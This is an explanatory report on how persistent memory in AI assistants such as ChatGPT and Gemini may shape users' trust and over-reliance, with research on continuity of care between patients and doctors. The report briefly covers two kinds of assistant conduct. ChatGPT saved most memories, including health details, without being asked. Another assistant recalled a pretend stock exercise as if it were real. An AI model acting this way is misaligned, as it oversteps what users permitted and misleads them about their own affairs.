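# How persistent memory changes people's reliance on AI assistants and the professional role they see in them

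## What does it mean for an assistant to remember someone, and for that person to over-rely on it?

An AI assistant's persistent memory is the information about a user that it keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. In a hypothetical case, a woman mentions to her assistant in March, while asking about something else, that she has been waking up with headaches. In June she opens a new conversation and asks how to cut down on coffee, without mentioning headaches. The assistant recommends cutting down over two or three weeks, because she had headaches in the spring and stopping caffeine abruptly could bring them back.

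Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now carry what people tell them from one conversation to the next, so they can bring up an earlier conversation as a friend or family doctor might. A person who feels remembered might start to treat the software like a doctor or therapist who has followed her for years. She might then take its advice more often than the advice deserves. Experiments are needed to find out whether either happens, but it helps to first understand what happens inside the software between conversations.

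### How an assistant remembers

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary conversation. By itself, the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is a separate layer around the model, and in most designs it involves four steps.

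The first is writing, in which a program, usually another language model, goes through the text during or after the March conversation and picks out what might matter later. The result is a short note, such as "has been waking with headaches". *Thinking Ahead* (2026), which describes a research system of this kind, calls such items "memory facts", meaning brief statements about a person's preferences, plans or past. Other systems keep a running summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that goes over many past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT has stored about the user.

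The note then has to be stored. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes memory stored outside the model, as text or in a database, from memory held in the model's own internal states or parameters. External memory is easier to inspect, correct and delete, but it needs upkeep. In the *Thinking Ahead* system, each later conversation adds new facts and updates old ones, and once fifty new facts have accumulated, a language model merges those that are close in meaning and time. Upkeep matters because notes go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller who asks for a dinner tip in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting Singapore restaurants. Similarly, if a note about headaches in March has no date, an assistant reading it in June can't tell that they may well be over.

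When the woman asks about coffee, the system next searches for relevant notes, a step called retrieval. A common method converts the question and each note into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the notes whose lists are closest to the question's. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context from it is likely to help. Some systems skip the search and supply all the notes every time.

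Last, the system inserts the notes into the text that the model processes. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this step as a formula. Let M be the set of notes and q the new question. The system joins them into one prompt,

p = [M ‖ q],

where the two bars simply mean "followed by". The model f, with parameters θ, then generates the answer y from that prompt:

y ~ f_θ( · | p).

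With memory switched off, p contains the question and no notes. The θ is the same either way. Unless the company has swapped in a newer version, the model that answers in June is identical to the one that answered in March, and the whole difference between a stranger and an old acquaintance is a few extra lines of text ahead of the question. (Companies may also use conversations to train later models. OpenAI has a separate setting for that on personal accounts, and it has nothing to do with how the headaches came up.)

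So the assistant works from edited notes, which leave out some details. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared a memory system that stores short facts with giving the model the complete past conversations. The complete conversations gave better factual recall on most of the tests, but the memory system became cheaper after roughly ten interactions. In the coffee case, the notes might mention the woman's headaches but omit her comment that they began the week she changed her pillow.

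Saved notes can also affect responses when the user hasn't asked for them to be used. In May 2025, Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. The sign was harmless, but Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, describes a more serious case, in which a saved note about depression and a prescribed antidepressant can shape health answers months after the original chat.

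Users don't see this machinery. A user may wrongly infer from one apt remark that the assistant has a full record of her or understands her case. An assistant may also hold a long file on someone and never visibly use it. Perceived memory, meaning how much a user feels the assistant remembers them, can therefore differ a good deal from what the system has stored. What is stored can affect a user's feelings only through perceived memory.

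### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

People use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably. Research on automation separates them, and the separation does a lot of work in what follows.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how trust relates to reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that can result. The paper links the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort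 than it saves.

The reverse, relying on an assistant despite doubting it, also happens and is probably the more important case for chat assistants. For example, someone may follow an assistant's advice at eleven at night because the alternative is a two-week wait for an appointment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system.

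Trust in an assistant and reliance on it don't always go together. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people in Britain were asked to approve or reject a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. They read the view of a panel of experts, decided, talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and decided again. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly had less trust in the chatbot's competence, yet they were more likely to end up siding with it. Yazan and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that such people may overrate their ability to judge the advice or may use it strategically despite a low opinion of its source. Participants who thought the chatbot competent also followed it more, but a researcher who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that those with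 more self-rated AI knowledge were less likely to follow it.

Neither trust nor reliance is bad in itself. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

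Another of their terms, functional specificity, fits memory closely. Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do, and low specificity when one overall impression determines their trust in every part. The woman in the example has good evidence that her assistant can recall a headache, but no new evidence about whether it knows what causes headaches. If her confidence in its recall makes her more confident in its medical knowledge, her trust has become less specific, and memory would have caused overtrust even though nobody said anything false.

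Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong or that the assistant is not fit to give. To show it, researchers have to know which advice was bad and count how often people followed it. Frequent use of the assistant or frequent agreement with it is not enough. Nor is a high score on a trust questionnaire, because over-reliance is a behaviour.

### Why more correct decisions can go with more over-reliance

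Suppose an assistant gives a person 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the person follows or ignores each one. Following right advice and ignoring wrong advice both count as correct decisions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Right advice ignored | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
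| Wrong advice ignored | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 82 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 50% | 70% |

Memory has helped by the usual measure, since correct decisions rise from 70 to 82. But over-reliance on the same 100 pieces of advice also rises, from 50% to 70%. Both figures are true, so a company could publish the first and a critic the second.

The table also shows that the improvement came from the person following more advice, both right and wrong. With memory, she follows 95% of the right advice instead of 75%, and 70% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. The gap is 25 points either way, so by that measure she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Her results improve because four fifths of the advice is right.

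In this example, memory prevents 16 cases of ignoring right advice but adds 4 cases of following wrong advice, so it is a net gain only if following wrong advice is less than four times as harmful as ignoring right advice. Suppose ignoring right advice does 1 unit of harm and following wrong advice does 10, which is plausible if the first means a few more tired mornings and the second means a delayed diagnosis. The total harm is then 20 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 120 without memory and 4 × 1 + 14 × 10 = 144 with it, so the person is worse off even though they make more correct decisions.

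If following a wrong piece of advice is ten times as harmful as ignoring a right one, someone who ignored all 100 pieces would have a total loss of only 80. Advice is then worth following only if its chance of being right exceeds 10 in 11, about 91%, and this assistant's advice is right 80% of the time. How much reliance is too much depends on the stakes as well as on the assistant, so habitually following its advice can be sensible for recipes but reckless for chest pain.

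Studies often report only how accurate people's final decisions were, without separate figures for over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance separately, and only eight reported under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Separate figures are presumably rarer in studies that did not set out to measure appropriate reliance.

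The over-reliance row also has a weakness, because some of the 14 wrong pieces of advice may have matched what the person was going to do anyway. That would be coincidence more than reliance. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise. With this design, the clearest evidence of over-reliance is a person switching away from a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

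Over-reliance is rarely this easy to identify in conversations with an assistant. The woman had made no decision about coffee that the assistant could overturn, and as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, influence in a chat builds up over many turns and can lie in how the assistant frames a problem. Often there is also no known right answer. For advice about a job or a marriage, they propose judging by outcomes, counting a person as over-reliant if she relied on the model and did not get the result she wanted. This is practical but seems too harsh as a definition, because sound advice sometimes turns out badly, and a person who took it did nothing wrong. Outcomes can stand in for right and wrong advice across a large group, where luck evens out, but they are a much weaker guide to any one decision.

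Raees and Papangelis note that most of this research measures reliance in one-off interactions and provides little evidence about how it develops over time. This further gap matters particularly for memory, because an assistant needs time to accumulate information about a person.

### The claim is a chain of four links

The usual worry about an assistant that remembers its users is that they will treat it like their doctor because it knows them, and so do what it tells them. This worry combines four separate claims.

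1. Memory makes people feel known.
2. Feeling known changes the perceived role, that is, what they take the assistant to be.
3. The new role raises trust.
4. Trust raises reliance beyond what the advice deserves.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The first fails if the woman never notices the remark about her headaches, or notices it and feels watched. The second seems the most speculative, because people feel known in many ways. The man at the café remembers her and starts on her order as she walks in, but she doesn't ask him about her headaches. For the chain to hold, she has to feel known the way a patient does, by something that resembles a longitudinal clinician, meaning a health professional who looks after the same person over years and is accountable for that care.

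An analogy supports the third link. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role, regardless of the individual's ability. The same is presumably true of doctors. If a user sees an assistant as a doctor, she may give it the trust that licensing and liability have earned for doctors, though she has no assurance that the assistant is subject to anything similar. This is an inference from human professions, and a user could just as well hold an assistant she sees as a doctor to a stricter standard than a search tool. The fourth link depends on two claims, that people follow more advice and that some of the additional advice they follow is bad.

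A randomised trial can test the effect of memory by assigning people by chance to an assistant with or without it. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so memory is the likely cause of a clear difference at the end. For ratings such as trust, researchers often report the effect size as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For shares, they report the difference in percentage points. The rise from 50% to 70% in the table is 20 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 40%.

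A trial that switches memory on and off tests the first link and the overall effect on reliance, but it does not by itself show that memory affects reliance through the chain. Memory could raise reliance by other routes. The advice might fit the person better, which would justify following it more often, or not having to explain everything again might make asking so easy that she stops looking elsewhere. Repeated exposure, meaning using the same assistant many times whether or not it remembers anything, could also build familiarity, so both groups need to use their assistant equally often. Memory is also only one form of personalisation, the tailoring of answers to what is known about a user. Yazan and colleagues tailored their chatbot's explanations to jobs and hobbies that people had entered in a questionnaire minutes earlier, and found no detectable change in trust or reliance. Their result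 does not show what months of being remembered might do.

The middle links are harder to test because experimenters can't switch on trust the way they can switch on memory. Studies usually measure trust and check statistically whether it accounts for the effect on reliance. Yazan and colleagues did this and found no sign that it did. They also warn that they measured trust after the decision, so the association between trusting the chatbot and following it cannot establish trust as a mechanism. A person who has just taken advice has a reason to think well of the adviser. A stronger design would vary a middle link directly, for instance by giving everyone the same answers from the same assistant but introducing it to some people as a health coach and to others as a search tool.

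Effects also shrink as they pass through a long chain. In the simplest model, where each step directly affects only the next, the strengths of the links multiply. If memory raised the feeling of being known by half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and each of the three later links passed on half of the effect, the final effect on reliance would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 4,000 people in each group. So even if all four links are real, a trial with a few hundred participants would most likely find no effect on reliance.

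## Which assistants remember their users, and how is memory presented?

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of its users on 13 February 2024. By late 2026, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta had also added some form of memory to their assistants. Over those years, deciding what to keep became mostly automatic, and companies that had first described memory as a way to save typing began to describe it as a way for the assistant to know its user.

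### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of short notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives an example in which a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI released memory more widely in April 2024. Free users had it by September, when OpenAI also added a notice that appears whenever the list changes.

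On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT started drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. Paying customers got this first, and in June free users got a lighter version that covers recent chats. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, while the details ChatGPT takes from past chats can change as the system updates what seems helpful.

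Whether users had to agree to ChatGPT's memory upgrade depended on where they lived. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the April rollout excluded the European Economic Area and the UK. When the free version followed, it switched on automatically for anyone who already had memory on, but The Decoder (2025) reported that users in Europe would first be prompted to opt in.

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT's default model would also use files a user had uploaded and, if connected, Gmail. The assistant can therefore now bring up things its user never told it. In June, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's memory list with a summary that ChatGPT writes in the background. OpenAI compares the old list to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

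Users can read and correct the new summary, but OpenAI's current help page on memory says that it may leave out details ChatGPT still uses, and that the "Sources" shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Some of the summary is also inferred. Caswell points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption by the system is much harder to see. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

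### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI

Google also expanded Gemini's memory in stages. In late 2024 Gemini had a feature called Saved info, which let users tell it what to keep. Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers* gives the examples of a vegetarian diet and an allergy. In early 2025 Gemini began recalling past chats for paying subscribers. On 13 August 2025 Google began extending this recall to free users under the name "Personal context". 9to5Google (2025) reported that the setting was on by default and would reach Europe some weeks later.

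Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can still enter facts by hand, but what they can inspect has become harder to read. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, writes that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's clean list of memories. While he was brainstorming fiction, Gemini brought up a made-up country from an unrelated older project. In another case, he had run a pretend stock-market exercise with an assistant and told it that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, when he was planning real investments, the assistant told him how much one of his fake stocks had gained, without the context that the exercise was pretend.

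*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini among the systems that retain and recall information from past conversations. Grush, who also uses Claude, warns that Claude or Gemini may retain an old editing rule after he has given it a new one, then switch between the two rules.

Microsoft introduced Copilot Memory on 4 April 2025, and Meta released its Meta AI app on 29 April, according to *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies have marketed memory (Gaertner, 2026). ChatGPT's upgrade came on 10 April, so in a single month three of the largest technology companies promoted assistants that remember their users.

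### What the stored memories contain

Dash and colleagues studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about real users, which outsiders seldom get to see. European data-protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, used this right to request their histories and then donated them to the study. Sixty-five of these users had saved memories in their files, 2,050 in all, or about 32 per person.

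The researchers then searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". They found such a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without one. A keyword search will miss some requests, particularly those in other languages, and nearly two thirds of the participants were European. Still, the true share would have to be several times higher to support the claim that users write their own memories. The result fits poorly with OpenAI's help page, which describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI's current page also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context.

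The most important finding for the comparison with doctors is that ChatGPT stored health details without being asked. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from noting down sensitive information, "like your health details", unless a user asked. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every memory. It put 7% of them in the special categories that European law protects most strictly, and 61% of those were about health. That is roughly 92 health memories, or one in 22 of all memories, and 35% of participants had at least one. Only 84 memories of any kind followed a detected request, so some of the health memories must have been unrequested, and probably nearly all were. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for personal data agreed with the researchers' own only 73% of the time on a sample of 100.

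Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of the memories contain psychological information, though most of it is less intimate than that term suggests. Nearly three quarters of those memories record a desire, which can be as ordinary as wanting a shorter email. Emotions appear in about 7% of all memories. One memory recorded something a therapist might write down, a person's fear of failure over major career decisions.

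The researchers judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, which is fairly reassuring about accuracy. The other 330 or so were not, and a user would have to read through the list to find them.

All of this describes the older list. The background summary usually involves no user request, because the system selects what to include. The newer design may also pick up more sensitive information. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and estimated that memories drawn from every message, not just those ChatGPT had picked, would reveal even more sensitive information. The imitations only loosely resembled ChatGPT's own note-taking, so the estimate suggests what the newer system might do but doesn't measure it.

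### Moving memories from one assistant to another

In March 2026 Google released a tool for importing memories into Gemini from a competing assistant. In the demonstration Gaertner describes, Gemini supplies a prompt, the user pastes it into the other assistant, and that assistant writes out what it has stored about the user. The user then pastes the answer into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". The pasted text in Google's mock-up is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and is described there as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories.

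Importing memories now lets an assistant "remember" a person on the first day she uses it. Before this was possible, being remembered and having used the same assistant for a long time nearly always went together, so it was hard to tell from ordinary use which one affected people. If people took to a Gemini with newly imported memories as readily as to an assistant they had used for a year, repeated exposure could not be the reason.

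Importing memories can also carry over mistakes. One company's model summarizes notes that were already summaries, and the next company's model receives the result without the original conversations. If the first assistant wrongly inferred that the woman with the headaches has migraines, the second would receive "migraines" as a fact.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI had once said ChatGPT would avoid saving health details unless users asked it to. On 7 January 2026, the company launched a product built around such details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT, open at first to a small group from a waiting list. Users could choose to connect apps such as Apple Health and, in the United States, their medical records.

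Health had its own memories. ChatGPT could use something from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, in a health conversation, but OpenAI promised that health information would never flow back. It repeated this promise in a help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*. Under this design, if the woman had described her headaches in Health in March, ChatGPT could not have drawn on them in an ordinary chat about coffee in June.

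OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But in the same post it offered help with understanding "patterns over time—not just moments of illness", which is close to how a family doctor might describe the job, and said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's answers. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, binds doctors and other healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, but it does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted. A critic quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* said the separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight".

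That separation lasted about six months. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened a revised version to adults across the United States. Connected health data could now inform any conversation with the user's permission, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). For example, ChatGPT might take a recent injury into account when someone asks about weekend plans. Conversations that use health data could also create memories for later chats, although ChatGPT would not create memories directly from medical records. People who had used the first version kept their old chats in a project with separate memory.

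OpenAI's reason was that, among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. It concluded that moving to another space was unnecessary. That may well be right, since a question about dinner can turn into a question about an allergy. But some people may have stayed outside because they didn't want a particular question next to their medical records, and the 70% figure doesn't show why people stayed outside.

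The terms changed again in the autumn. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data. By late November the default was "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. That setting comes after "Allow read actions" in a list that runs from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. OpenAI also said in July that it would not train its models on conversations that used connected data, whatever the user's settings. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November 2026, it may use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, but the connected records themselves remain excluded. OpenAI trains on ordinary chats unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

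ChatGPT can now also start the conversation, and may send an update when new medical records arrive or a new trend appears in the connected data. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, reports that the November release also brought health data to Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant, which can use it for reminders and suggestions. Contacting users first is the closest the product comes to the work of a clinician who follows patients over time. A surgery does something similar when it phones a patient about a blood result, but someone at the surgery is answerable if nobody calls.

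OpenAI is more careful with memory in ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version it sells to healthcare organisations. The improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it, because their HIPAA contract doesn't cover the feature. This contractual limit isn't evidence about whether memory makes the advice worse. A patient can use a kind of memory with ChatGPT at home, but her doctor has to keep her details out of the feature at work.

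### The language of being known

Gaertner traces how companies have gone from saying they remember information to saying they remember the user's whole life. The table combines some of the lines he collected with two from other reports and one from OpenAI's announcement.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | "saves you from having to repeat information" | Gaertner |
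| November 2024 | Google, on Saved info | "a user manual, designed by you" | Gaertner |
| 4 April 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | "remembers not just what you said, but who you are" | Gaertner |
| 10 April 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "get to know you over your life" | Neowin |
| 29 April 2025 | Meta, on its AI app | "built to get to know you" | Gaertner |
| August 2025 | Michael Siliski, a Gemini product director | "learns and truly understands you" | PPC Land's *Gemini introduces temporary chats and personalization features* |
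| June 2026 | OpenAI | "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you" | OpenAI |

OpenAI's help pages are much drier than its announcements. They state that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation", that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant, and that the summary is a high-level view. The privacy notice classifies what a user tells ChatGPT about her symptoms as "Personal Data", some of which may count as "Consumer Health Data" under the laws of Washington state and Nevada. The announcements and help pages don't strictly contradict each other, since a system could know someone well without keeping every detail. But someone who read only the announcements would probably expect a fuller record than the help pages describe.

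Gaertner makes a related point about Google's import tool, which is marketed around being known, though the pasted text is labeled a log. He argues that a friend forgets, misremembers and checks in, and that a log does none of these. He seems right that these systems mostly don't check in, but wrong about forgetting and misremembering. Grush's fake stock is a case of misremembering, and OpenAI built its new system partly because old memories went stale.

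Journalists have described assistants in more personal terms than the companies have. After Meta's announcement in January 2025, a TechRadar headline called Meta AI "the friend that remembers everything about you". Fierce Healthcare used the phrase "personalized health companion" in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, a post for Canadian users, Google itself compares Gemini to a partner who is "already up to speed".

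This wording shows how companies and the press present memory, but it doesn't show how users see it. Someone can read that Gemini truly understands her and still treat it as a search box. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), a user sees the upgrade that Altman was so pleased with as a file on himself.

These lines all present the assistant as a friend, partner or companion, not as a doctor or therapist. Where OpenAI writes about health, it says outright that the product doesn't replace medical care. If users come to see the assistant as a clinician anyway, it is more likely because of what it does, such as comparing this month's blood test with the last one, than because of anything these companies have called it.

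## What does continuity do between patients and doctors?

The closest human comparison for an assistant that remembers is a family doctor who has looked after the same person for years. Such a doctor provides what researchers call continuity of care, which is care kept coherent over time by shared information, consistent management and a lasting relationship. Patients with more of it tend to trust their doctors more, go into hospital less often and live longer. It is uncertain how much of this the doctors cause, and an assistant's memory could reproduce only some of what they do.

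### Shared records, a shared plan and a relationship

The most widely used definition comes from a 2003 review by Haggerty and colleagues, which *Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care* quotes. Continuity, on this definition, is the extent to which a patient experiences separate healthcare events as connected and suited to her medical needs and circumstances. Haggerty and colleagues divided it into three kinds:

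- Informational continuity: whoever treats the patient has the relevant facts about her past, her circumstances and her preferences.
- Management continuity: the people who treat her follow a consistent plan and adapt it as her needs change.
- Relational continuity: she has an ongoing relationship with one or more of them.

Suppose the woman with the headaches told her general practitioner (GP) about them in March, and a colleague saw her in June because the GP was away. If the colleague read the March note, she had informational continuity. If he also followed the GP's plan, such as checking her blood pressure if the headaches lasted more than six weeks, she had management continuity too. But if she had never met him, she had no relational continuity with him.

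An assistant's persistent memory is informational continuity almost by definition. It might also add some management continuity, for instance by reminding a user about a blood pressure check. However, *Continuity and coordination of care* traces the concept of continuity to around 1950, when it meant a doctor's attitude of continuous responsibility for patients, and dates the shift towards connected care histories to the 1970s.

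Goff, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care* that patients can't directly experience informational continuity. A patient learns that a doctor has read her notes only when the doctor mentions something from them. Users' sense that an AI assistant remembers them depends on the same kind of cue.

### What the indices count

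Most studies measure continuity by counting visits. The Usual Provider of Care index is the share of a patient's visits that were with her usual doctor, often the one she saw most. If seven of her ten visits were with that doctor, her score is 0.7.

The Bice-Boxerman index also takes account of how she spread the other visits. With n visits in total and n_j visits to doctor j, it is

(Σ n_j² − n) / (n(n − 1)),

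which in this case is (49 + 4 + 1 − 10) / 90, or 0.49. That is the probability that two different visits, picked at random from the ten, were to the same doctor. If she had made all three of her other visits to a single doctor, the first index would still be 0.7, but the Bice-Boxerman index would rise to 0.53.

Average scores on the Usual Provider index vary widely between countries. Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, quote 0.78 for Norway, 0.61 for England and 0.33 for Sweden.

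Someone who takes every question to one assistant would score 1 on both indices, even with memory switched off. The indices count contacts and don't measure what the doctor or assistant knows about the person or whether it is responsible for them. Among doctors, the count is a reasonable stand-in for both, because a GP who sees a patient ten times can hardly avoid learning about them and is responsible for their care each time. Even then, *Continuity of care and patient-reported experiences in Norwegian general practice* notes that researchers only infer the relationship from the visits.

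Researchers have paid much less attention to the kind of continuity an assistant has. Kartikapallil, Caicedo Arroyave and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity of care in UK primary care*, reviewed 180 papers. Eleven dealt with how to measure continuity, and all of those were about relational continuity.

### Longer relationships and fewer deaths

*Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of more than 15 million patients in nine countries. The reviewers concluded that higher continuity with a GP probably reduces premature deaths and hospital admissions by 10–15% each, and emergency department visits by 10–20%. Sixteen of the 18 studies found a benefit. The percentages are rough because the studies compared different amounts of continuity in different ways, so the reviewers couldn't pool them. They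 rated the certainty of all three results as moderate on GRADE, a standard scale for medical evidence.

About four fifths of the people counted in the mortality result were in the study by Sandvik and colleagues. Nearly everyone in Norway has a named GP, so the researchers could group 4,552,978 people by how long they had had the same GP and count how many in each group used out-of-hours services, had an emergency admission or died during 2018. The table gives the odds of each outcome compared with people who had had their GP for one year, adjusted for differences between the patients and between the doctors.

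| Years with the same GP | Out-of-hours care | Emergency admission | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| More than 15 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

After more than 15 years, the odds of dying that year were a quarter lower. *Relationship between Longitudinal Continuity of Primary Care and Likelihood of Death* (Leleu and Minvielle, 2013) used French insurance records to follow 325,742 patients for three years. It also found a lower death rate among patients with greater continuity, by 4% for each 0.1 increase in the Bice-Boxerman continuity index.

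Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall with each added span of years indicates that continuity causes the benefit, but their design cannot support a conclusion that strong.

### How illness can produce the same pattern

In Norway, people who had had the same GP for more than 15 years were less likely to die in 2018 than those who had had theirs for a year, after researchers adjusted for age, recorded illnesses, education and several other factors. Before adjustment, the long-standing patients had a higher death rate, at 1.4% compared with 0.7%, but they were also 21 years older on average.

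The result therefore depends on how well the adjustment accounts for patients' illnesses. Sandvik and colleagues acknowledge that their illness score leaves out psychiatric conditions. A person with severe depression may move house more often, lose her GP each time and die younger, even if changing doctors doesn't affect her health. If enough people were like her, death rates would fall steadily with years on a GP's list even if continuity had no effect on survival.

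Illness can also lower a continuity score directly. A patient who suddenly gets worse can't wait for her own GP, so she sees whoever is free, and she is more likely to end up in hospital. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, looked for this effect among 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90. They gave each patient one score for her own visits and another for the visits of everyone else on the same GP's list. Suppose a GP's list has three patients, A, B and C. If B made 3 of her 7 visits to that GP and C made all 12 of hers, A's second score is 15/19, or 0.79, however ill A is.

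An increase of 0.2 in patients' own scores was associated with 8.3% fewer deaths the following year. This association disappeared when the researchers used other patients' scores instead. The same switch reduced the association with emergency admissions for conditions that good primary care can usually keep under control, from 8.1% fewer admissions to 1.9% fewer.

Engström and colleagues include this study among their four on mortality, but they report only the 8.3%. Most of its patients presumably also appear in the study by Sandvik and colleagues, since both counted deaths among Norwegians in 2018. The evidence that continuity itself prolongs life is therefore weaker than it looks in the review. The alternative score also has a flaw, because it measures what a practice offers and so misses a patient who has built a close relationship with a GP whom most people on the list seldom manage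 to see.

The French result also weakened, from 4% fewer deaths to 2%, when Leleu and Minvielle used continuity scores from two years earlier. This could have happened if some patients' continuity fell because they were already dying, or if recent care matters more.

Randomised trials could separate these explanations, but there are very few. Leleu and Minvielle cite two that improved continuity and found greater satisfaction and fewer hospital admissions, though neither looked at deaths. Researchers can't randomly assign patients to a 15-year relationship with a doctor, whereas an assistant's memory is much easier to test in a trial. In 2014, England tried to improve continuity by having practices give patients aged 75 and over a named GP. Sandvik and colleagues cite an evaluation of 139 practices which found that, two years later, personal continuity had not improved and emergency admissions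 had not fallen.

### Trust, disclosure and following advice

Trust is more relevant than mortality to the worry about AI assistants. Patients who see a regular clinician report significantly higher trust, according to *The hidden impact of workforce instability on patient trust*, which notes that most of this evidence is also observational. Patients may keep seeing a doctor because they already trust her.

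Patients also tell a familiar doctor more. Kartikapallil and colleagues describe studies in which people were reluctant to share sensitive information with a GP they didn't know and often preferred to wait longer to see their own. In one, people with rheumatoid arthritis saw poor continuity as a barrier to discussing their mood.

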